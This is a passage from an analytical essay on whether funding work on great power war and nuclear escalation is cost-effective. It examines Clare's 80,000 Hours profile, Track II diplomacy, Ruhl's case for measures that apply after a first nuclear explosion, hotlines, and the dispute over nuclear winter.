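In Clare's version, over 99% of the modelled risk comes through new weapons, although he was unsure of the probability of each step on that route. He expected further research to change some of his inputs by a factor of ten. He was even less sure how tension affects cooperation, so he left that route out of the model. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it had no feedback between its steps. It also left out regional conflicts that draw in great powers, which Kempkey and colleagues later studied.

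### Why 80,000 Hours recommends it

The case for working on great power war doesn't depend on the problem being neglected. *Great power conflict* estimates that about 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities work on the most important parts of the problem, compared with an older estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI. This figure is based on the assumption that 5% of a much larger workforce is relevant. If only 1% is, the number falls to 2,600, still more than six times 400.

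The case for working on great power war also doesn't depend on the problem being easy. Researchers disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works, so even an influential adviser may not know what to recommend. Nuclear deterrence might make great power wars ten times less likely but ten times deadlier, in which case it wouldn't change the expected number of deaths. If nobody knows whether a policy helps, a funder can't make progress by spending more on it.

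Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount, but reducing tension could lower five risks at once. With five times the benefit and a tenth of the tractability, working on war would be half as good as working on a specific risk. He therefore advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective working on war.

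Even half may be too high, because war is not the only cause of the specific risks. Clare attributes only half of the nuclear risk to major conflict. If that were also true of bioweapons, AI and future weapons, and all five risks were equally large, cutting the chance of war by 1% would do three times as much good as cutting one risk by 1%, rather than five times. Work on war would then be three tenths as good as work on a single risk. But the tenfold difference in difficulty is also a guess, and if the true difference were threefold, the two kinds of work would be equally good.

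The recommendation makes more sense as career advice, which is what 80,000 Hours gives, than as advice to funders. A person who speaks Mandarin and understands American foreign policy might easily be three times more effective working on war than on vaccines. A funder can choose more freely between problems, so it needs a stronger reason to prefer the harder one.

### Whether narrower tasks answer the objection

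Clare argues that some parts of the problem are more neglected or more tractable than the whole. He suggests five:

- becoming an expert on a dangerous relationship, such as the one between the United States and China
- improving how governments manage crises, for example through hotlines
- studying important foreign policies, such as sanctions and deterrence
- improving international agreements on weapons of mass destruction and new military technology
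- improving how individual countries control such weapons

Having some easier parts is a legitimate reason to recommend a hard problem. As Plant argued, money goes to particular solutions, and a problem deserves as much priority as the best of them. But the funder also has to assess how much of the risk the easier part accounts for. Suppose accidents and false alarms cause a fifth of the risk of great power war. Better warning systems that halved that share would reduce the total risk by a tenth, however tractable the work was. This limit matters because Clare thinks the next great power war is more likely to result from a leader's decision than from an accident.

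The last two tasks mostly address problems other than the outbreak of war. Better control of bioweapons would make a war less destructive, and might prevent an accidental release in peacetime, but it would do little to stop a war from starting. Clare says there are more concrete proposals for this kind of work than for reducing tension. That is a good reason to fund biosecurity, but it doesn't show that great power war is tractable.

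Crisis management answers the objection because someone can say what would change and how that would prevent a war. Expertise on a bilateral relationship answers it less well. Clare recommends first gaining experience and contacts, then supporting good policies and resisting bad ones as they arise, and he can't say in advance which policies those will be. This may be a sensible way to spend a career, but a funder would have to rely on people's judgement because there would be no specific remedy to evaluate.

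Clare also thinks that the difficulty of carrying out policy holds the field back more than a lack of research does. If he is right, a funder should be cautious about paying for more studies unless a particular official needs the results.

### What further research changed

Great power war was once a candidate for exploratory research. In the talk *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Tse (2018) compared it to tobacco, which kills people through many different diseases. He thought peace movements and governments already gave the general problem a lot of attention but neglected the dangers of new technologies, such as conflicts over mining in space or deliberately changing the climate.

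He was most uncertain about solvability. Dialogue might not help if the two sides' interests conflict, and trade might promote peace only if leaders expect it to continue. He therefore recommended disentanglement research, which means working out which questions are important and how they relate.

80,000 Hours later listed great power conflict among issues that might be as pressing as its top priorities but that it hadn't investigated enough to know. It pointed readers to a talk that assessed the risks by scale, solvability and neglectedness, and asked for research on preventing the most dangerous wars. It presented such problems as possible projects for people willing to explore them, partly because what they learned would be valuable to others.

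Research then made the risk estimates more detailed. Founders Pledge put the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at about one in three over the next 100 years. This is the same fraction as Clare's current figure, but for a much larger war over a much longer period. By 2022, he had lowered his estimate for such a war this century to about 10%, and put the risk of an extinction-level war at just under 1%. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) explains that the extinction figure relied on Braumoeller's power law. In the profile, 1% became the upper end of the range.

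Tractability has changed less. A second report by Founders Pledge, on competition over transformative technologies, still calls tractability the biggest concern, because states have strong incentives to compete and some people within them benefit from the competition. It suggests a few remedies, such as research on improving the safety culture of government agencies, and concludes that the possibilities deserve further exploration.

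When 80,000 Hours first published Clare's profile in 2023, it called great power war less pressing than its highest priorities, mainly because the problem seemed less neglected and harder to solve. It now ranks great power war among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. Clare's two main estimates haven't changed, and the current version of the profile still calls the problem very difficult. The new material is largely about AI, so the problem seems to have moved up because of its links to the dangers of AI, without new evidence that anyone can prevent a war.

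### Unofficial diplomacy as a test case

This research has probably examined Track II diplomacy more closely than any other remedy. Track II diplomacy is unofficial talks between people from rival countries, such as scientists and former officials. If serving officials take part, the talks are called Track 1.5. Founders Pledge considered Track II diplomacy highly neglected and highly promising, and has since supported dialogues on nuclear weapons and AI. According to Founders Pledge, philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such dialogues involving the United States.

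Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Christian Ruhl, explains that one way the talks might work is by easing a security dilemma, in which two states that want only to defend themselves each mistake the other's preparations for aggression. After the United States gave up biological weapons, for instance, Soviet officials apparently took its continued research on defences as a sign of a hidden offensive programme, as Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet programme, recalled. Better contact between experts might have corrected the mistake.

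For a dialogue to reduce the risk of war in this way, several things have to happen:

1. The participants learn something true about the other side, or find a solution that officials have missed.
2. They have good reason to believe it.
3. They tell officials who can use it.
4. The officials make a different decision as a result.
5. That decision makes war less likely.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, 1 dialogue in 32 would succeed. Ruhl therefore advises funders to look for organisers and participants who can reach decision-makers. He thinks the strongest argument for Track II is that it can bring a neglected danger to the attention of leaders in several countries at once, including closed societies where foreign donors can't easily fund policy research.

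The best historical example is the Pugwash Conferences, at which American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* examines whether the conferences helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept limits on missile defences in 1972. The American scientists argued that such defences would lead the other side to build more missiles and give an advantage to whoever struck first.

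Martin found strong evidence that the talks changed participants' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further meetings. It is less certain that the talks affected Soviet policy. Some of the scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but hardly any record survives of what the scientists told them. Martin thought it about equally likely that the leaders already expected missile defences to fail and would have accepted the limits anyway. After the study, Martin's supervisor became more supportive of funding Track II in certain cases.

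She had chosen Pugwash because it was a likely success. That choice is reasonable if a few large successes account for most of the value of unofficial diplomacy. But a funder also needs to know how many dialogues fail for each one that succeeds, which a study of one success can't show.

Statistical evidence is weaker still. Founders Pledge cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt suggesting that official mediation is 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompany it. Ruhl warns against relying on it, because the disputes with unofficial talks may differ from the others. Suppose unofficial talks have no effect, and governments that are ready to compromise settle 60% of their disputes while other governments settle 30%. If 70% of disputes with unofficial talks involve governments ready to compromise, but only 40% of disputes without them do, the settlement rate will be 51% with talks and 42%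 without, which is about 1.2 times as high.

Ruhl also sets aside psychological research on contact between groups. One review of many studies found that people with more contact tend to be less prejudiced, but the correlation was −0.215, so contact accounts for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Wars between states may have little to do with prejudice anyway.

The talks are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if they rarely work. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. At $200,000 and the lower estimate of 8.6 million expected deaths, a session would be as cost-effective as the health programme if it removed 1 part in 215,000 of the risk, which is equivalent to a 1 in 2,150 chance of reducing the risk by 1%. But no study could detect such a small chance, and an equal chance of increasing the risk by 1% would cancel the benefit. The talks could increase the risk if, for example,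 a government used them to spread false information or participants revealed how to build something dangerous. Ruhl suggests that organisers put some topics off limits and ask for evidence for factual claims.

Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) nevertheless describes the backchannel diplomacy it wants to expand as "proven". This is a much stronger claim than Ruhl's own report makes, which says it doesn't make a definitive case that the talks work. Founders Pledge is also one of the largest funders of these dialogues, so it is not a neutral judge. *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a group that Founders Pledge has since helped create to make the dialogues more effective.

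Researchers could test the early steps at modest cost. Before and after a dialogue, they could ask participants to predict what the other government will do over the next year, then check whether the talks made the predictions more accurate. They could also ask officials what they heard from participants and whether they used it. A dialogue that improved nobody's predictions and reached no officials would probably not be worth repeating. Good results would justify more funding, although funders would still have to use judgement to estimate the effect on the risk of war.

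## Nuclear war after the first weapon is used

Unofficial talks, like most of what donors pay for in this field, aim to prevent war. Christian Ruhl, who assessed those talks for Founders Pledge, argues in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023) that donors should also plan for prevention to fail, and that their next dollar would probably do more good if spent on limiting a nuclear war that has already begun. He accepts that nobody can estimate how well such measures would work. He bases his argument on how much worse large nuclear wars are than small ones, and on how few donors try to keep a small one from growing.

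### Left and right of boom

Ruhl pictures events on a timeline with the first nuclear explosion, or "boom", in the middle. Disarmament, peace campaigns and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons lie to the left. The main measures to the right of boom are:

- Escalation control, which tries to keep a war of one or a few weapons from becoming an all-out exchange.
- War termination, which means finding terms on which both sides would stop, and a way to agree on them.
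- Hotlines, which let the leaders or armed forces of rival states communicate directly.
- Civil defence, which protects the population with shelters, food stockpiles and ways to produce food after a disaster.

Some measures apply both before and after the first weapon is used. A hotline can help prevent the first explosion or the second, and a state that has suffered one nuclear attack still wants to deter another.

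Private donors would mostly pay for research on these subjects. For example, researchers could use wargames and the history of other conflicts to estimate how often limited wars stay limited. They could also study whether states can change the size, detonation altitude or targets of their weapons to reduce the smoke from a war and still deter an attack.

Ruhl repeats a story about the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's leading experts on ending a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn said he had assigned two junior people to the subject for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it.

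### Why the size of the war matters

Ruhl cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which estimates that if India and Pakistan used 100 bombs similar in size to the one dropped on Hiroshima, the explosions alone would kill 27 million people. More than 250 million others could starve, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and damage harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Both figures are higher than the 7 million to 14 million deaths expected if deaths rose in proportion to the number of bombs, given that the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people.

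Climate scientists disagree about how severe this effect would be. Xia and colleagues assume that farmers don't adapt to the cold, and Reisner and colleagues found that such a war would cool the world by at most half a degree, mainly near the poles. Ruhl replies that half the estimated famine deaths would still be more than 100 million. But if Reisner and colleagues are right, there might be hardly any famine.

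A larger war also has to be likely enough to deserve priority. One critic of the focus on large wars argues that the sizes of conventional wars follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. Of the wars that exceed a given death toll, only 2.5% would then exceed ten times that toll, and these would account for a quarter of the expected deaths. With Clauset's exponent of 0.53, the largest wars would account for nearly all of them.

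Conventional wars are a poor guide here, and a simple calculation supports Ruhl. Suppose a nuclear war that stays limited kills 200,000 people and an all-out war kills a billion. Escalation then causes most of the expected deaths if more than 1 in 5,000 limited wars escalate, and few people would put the chance lower than that.

### Who pays for what

In October 2022, Ruhl read the descriptions of grants listed under nuclear issues in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants, and picked out any that might concern the period after first use. He also checked Open Philanthropy's grants database and other funders' websites. By his count, at most one thirtieth of the money went to measures for that period. James Acton, who co-directs a nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ruhl he would be surprised if the share was that high.

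Ruhl estimates that philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security before the field's largest donor left. One thirtieth of that is about $1.6 million, which leaves more than $45 million for prevention and general work.

The MacArthur Foundation, the donor that left, had given around $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020. Its goal, adopted in 2015, was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw evidence that its grantees were having an effect in many areas but "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* says the decision to leave followed a midpoint review. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* puts the last round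 of grants, from 2020 to 2023, at over $30 million. The field therefore lost its largest donor because of a judgement about the tractability of one very ambitious goal.

Estimates of the resulting gap differ. Subtracting MacArthur's grants from Ruhl's total leaves about $32 million a year. Toma (*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, 2022) expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year, because new funders such as Longview Philanthropy were arriving. Later that year the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed, and so did its foundation, which had made a large grant partly for nuclear work. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* gives a total of around $30 million.

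Since then, some funders have begun to pool their money. Founders Pledge reports that in 2025 it co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, PAX sapiens and Carnegie, because many promising projects cost more than a single funder could provide. The consortium chose 12 of the nearly 500 applications to its first open call. The number of applications suggests many people want to do this work, but it doesn't show how much of the new money will go to limiting a war.

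The one-thirtieth share could change quickly. Founders Pledge also lists a $2.5 million grant to launch a project called "Averting Armageddon". If all of that went to limiting nuclear war, the grant alone would exceed the $1.6 million that Ruhl's figures imply for a whole year.

### How neglect stands in for an estimate

Ruhl uses the term "impact multiplier" for a feature of the world that makes one kind of grant more effective than another. In global health, helping the poorest people is a large multiplier because a dollar is worth more to them. A donor can combine several multipliers to rank options without calculating the lives saved per dollar.

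Donors can also multiply their impact by influencing government budgets. In the early 1990s, the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur paid for research on securing the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The research probably sped up an American programme that spent over $5 billion. Ruhl guesses that the grants came to at most $10 million and deserve a tenth of the credit, so each donated dollar would have produced $50 of government spending. However, like the study of Pugwash, this example is a famous success, so it may overstate what a typical grant achieves.

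For measures right of boom, the multiplier is neglect. If one thirtieth of the money goes to limiting nuclear war, 29 times as much goes to everything else. Using the comparison of two problems from earlier,

value of a dollar on limitation / value of a dollar on prevention = scale ratio × tractability ratio × 29.

The scale ratio is close to one if nearly all the harm comes from escalation. Ruhl sees no good evidence on the tractability ratio, so he starts by treating the two kinds of work as about equally tractable. A dollar spent on limitation then does up to 29 times as much good as a dollar spent on prevention.

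This conclusion holds even if limiting a nuclear war is probably impossible. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can limit one, and a 10% chance that limitation is as tractable as prevention. The expected advantage is still a factor of 2.9. It disappears only when the chance that limitation is impossible exceeds about 97%.

But the 29 is based only on private grants, and governments do most of the work on nuclear weapons. Ruhl notes that US Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war, has to plan for what happens after first use, but he couldn't find out how much it spends on this. 80,000 Hours estimates that total spending on nuclear security is around $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality. The table uses invented shares to show how Ruhl's multiplier changes if governments and others, who supply the remaining $970 million, spend a larger share on limitation than donors do.

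| Share of the $970 million spent on limitation | All spending on limitation | Spending on prevention per dollar on limitation | Chance of hopelessness at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, as in philanthropy | $33 million | $29 | 97% |
| 10% | $98 million | $9 | 89% |
| 25% | $244 million | $3 | 68% |

In the bottom row, a donor who is 70% sure that nuclear war can't be limited should prefer prevention. Ruhl would answer that military planners study how to win, so their work is a poor substitute for research on how to stop a war. Acton adds that officials are easier to influence on a subject they already think about. Both points are reasonable, but showing that the research is neglected isn't enough to establish either of them.

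Ruhl's other principle is robust diversification, which he borrows from Founders Pledge's work on climate change. Under this principle, donors should combine strategies that are unlikely to fail together and favour those that still help in the worst situations. Limiting a war seems to meet both criteria, since it matters only once prevention has failed.

Choosing strategies that don't fail together brings a small gain compared with a factor of 29. Suppose a prevention programme and a limitation programme each have a 50% chance of cutting the expected harm by a fifth, and otherwise do nothing. If exactly one of them always works, 80% of the harm remains. If their outcomes are independent, 81% remains on average, and if they always succeed or fail together, 82%. The two may also tend to fail together, since leaders reckless enough to use a nuclear weapon may be too reckless to stop.

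Multipliers only compare two nuclear projects with each other, so they can't show that either is better than buying mosquito nets. When Ruhl compares nuclear work with other causes, he again needs a figure for tractability. In an appendix, he assumes that doubling philanthropic spending, at a cost of $32.1 million, would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 1%. He warns that the entire calculation "hinges on this highly subjective input".

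### Why donors have stayed away

Ruhl offers eight possible explanations for the neglect, and most are unrelated to whether the work would succeed. Some donors oppose any use of nuclear weapons on principle and don't rank nuclear wars by size. Some find the subject too technical, or worry about how funding it would look to their boards. Researchers may not propose projects they expect funders to reject, and both groups may follow government departments that concentrate on prevention.

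Politics may also discourage people on the left and the right from addressing the subject. Acton thinks the left avoids it because admitting that a nuclear war might be controlled could help justify new low-yield weapons. People on the right avoid it because they don't want to look like Dr Strangelove, the deranged adviser in Stanley Kubrick's film.

The other two explanations are that donors think limitation is impossible or dangerous. Ruhl replies to the first that nobody knows whether limitation is possible, because no war has tested it. The summary in the online edition of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* also describes the tractability of escalation control as unknown. This reply is adequate if the multiplier is really 29, since a small chance of success is then enough, but it is much weaker if governments already devote a quarter of their work to limitation.

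Some informed people doubt that anyone can limit a nuclear war. Ruhl cites research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who found that Chinese experts expect nuclear escalation to be impossible to control once it starts. China has therefore not designed its forces for limited strikes. But governments have reason to exaggerate this danger, because an enemy who believes that any nuclear attack will lead to all-out war may be less likely to attack.

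Ruhl's evidence for the ideological explanation comes largely from conversations with specialists, and Acton, whom he quotes most, runs a programme that could apply for grants of this kind. An anonymous survey of specialists and grantmakers could provide better evidence fairly cheaply. If informed doubt explains the neglect, those who have studied escalation most should be the most pessimistic about tractability, and foundations should have records of proposals they rejected as unworkable. If ideology explains it, estimates of tractability should depend more on people's politics than on their expertise, and many foundations will never have considered the question.

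The consortium's nearly 500 applications could provide another test. If hardly any concerned the period after first use, researchers' lack of interest is part of the explanation. If many did, the reasons for rejecting them would show whether reviewers doubted the methods, thought the goal was impossible or disliked the subject.

### Hotlines as a test

Hotlines are the simplest measure on Ruhl's list, so they should be among the easiest to evaluate. The best known connects Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular belief, because writing gives translators time and reduces misunderstanding. Later technology made it faster.

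Leaders have used the hotline between Moscow and Washington in crises. During the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages over it. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

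A hotline is useless if nobody answers. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The American and Chinese presidents agreed that November to restore military communications, but progress over the next few months was slow.

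These cases show that a hotline can carry a useful message and that a government can ignore one. They don't show how much hotlines reduce the risk of war, because, as with unofficial talks, the governments that communicate may be the ones already willing to compromise. Without a hotline, their leaders might also have used an embassy or a public statement.

None of these cases involved a nuclear attack, and a communication line that works in peacetime may not survive one. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can produce an electromagnetic pulse that, according to 80,000 Hours, could destroy electronics and power systems 100 to 1,000 km away. Engineers could find out whether the equipment would keep working, but it is much harder to predict whether a leader would believe a message from a government that had just destroyed a city.

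Even a tiny reduction in the chance of escalation could justify the cost. The estimates that Ruhl collects put the chance of a nuclear war at roughly 1% a year, though they define nuclear war in different ways. Suppose half of these wars would escalate and kill a billion people each. If a better hotline cut that share to 49%, it would prevent 100,000 expected deaths a year. But nobody could detect a change that small, so a donor would have to rely on intermediate results, such as whether officials answer during exercises and how quickly they understand each other.

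By that standard, hotlines are only partly tractable. A private organisation could design or test the equipment, but getting Chinese officials to answer is a diplomatic problem that more money for equipment won't solve. Donors can at least pay for the two sides to discuss it. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* describes a $200,000 grant that restarted what it calls the only bilateral dialogue between Americans and Chinese on strategic nuclear issues.

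### Whether preparation makes war more acceptable

The main objection to this work is that leaders who think they can limit or survive a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. 80,000 Hours warns that work on nuclear security carries a real risk of causing harm. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert who commented on a draft of Ruhl's work, recalled that people associated Kahn's enthusiasm for escalation control and civil defence with a way of thinking that seemed to drive the arms race. He added that researchers could still do such work with integrity.

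Ruhl accepts that the concern is fair but makes three replies. Accidents and misunderstandings can start a nuclear war even if every leader is terrified of one. Civil defence might deter an attack by making its results less certain. Whether preparation encourages risk-taking is itself a question for research.

His own evidence about China strengthens the objection. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese leaders hold back from even limited nuclear use because they believe escalation can't be controlled. Research that persuaded them otherwise might remove that restraint.

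A measure that makes escalation less likely could also make leaders more willing to risk first use, so whether it helps depends partly on how much it reduces escalation. If a measure cut the chance that a limited nuclear war escalates from 50% to 40%, first use would have to become 25% more likely to cancel the benefit. If half of all first uses would be accidents, which reassurance doesn't affect, deliberate first use would have to become 50% more likely. But if the measure cut the chance of escalation only from 50% to 49.5%, it would do net harm if first use became just over 1% more likely. If it had no effect on escalation but leaders believed it did, any extra willingness to take risks would only do harm.

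The objection is therefore strongest against measures that reassure leaders but do not work. It applies much less to a hotline than to missile defence or shelters, because a hotline does little to make a nuclear war look winnable.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

People who study resilient foods, which farmers and factories could produce with little sunlight during a nuclear winter, face the same objection. In an online debate, a critic argued that such preparation might reduce the urgency of preventing nuclear war and help governments justify keeping their arsenals.

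A researcher on resilient foods replied by estimating that moral hazard would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of preparing. Studies of nuclear winter in the 1980s raised the expected death toll roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, and arsenals fell by about 20% while the Cold War continued. The researcher guessed that this reduced the potential damage by only 10%, because the weapons removed would have hit less populated areas. The researcher then divided that 10% by the increase of about 1,000% in expected deaths to get 1%.

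Percentages are misleading over a tenfold range. On a logarithmic scale, the same figures give ln(0.9)/ln(10), or about −0.05. If preparation halved the expected death toll, the damage arsenals could do would rise by about 3%, which is far less than the benefit. The critic's reply is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much of the 20% reduction was due to fear of nuclear winter, and the calculation covers the size of arsenals but not leaders' willingness to use them.

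Scientists haven't settled how likely a severe nuclear winter is. 80,000 Hours counts nine studies, and Alan Robock or Brian Toon, who both expect severe cooling, co-wrote six of them. The main opposing study came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the atomic bomb. 80,000 Hours suspects that background and funding may have influenced both groups.

Preparing food supplies nevertheless has two advantages over most other work on what happens after the first weapon is used. Researchers can test it, and it would also help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. The researcher on resilient foods reported that a few million dollars had paid for studies suggesting that the world could feed everyone after such a disaster, at prices most people could afford. The critic accepted that food preparation seemed tractable, but still put prevention first because nobody has shown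 how to prepare for most of the other consequences of a nuclear war.
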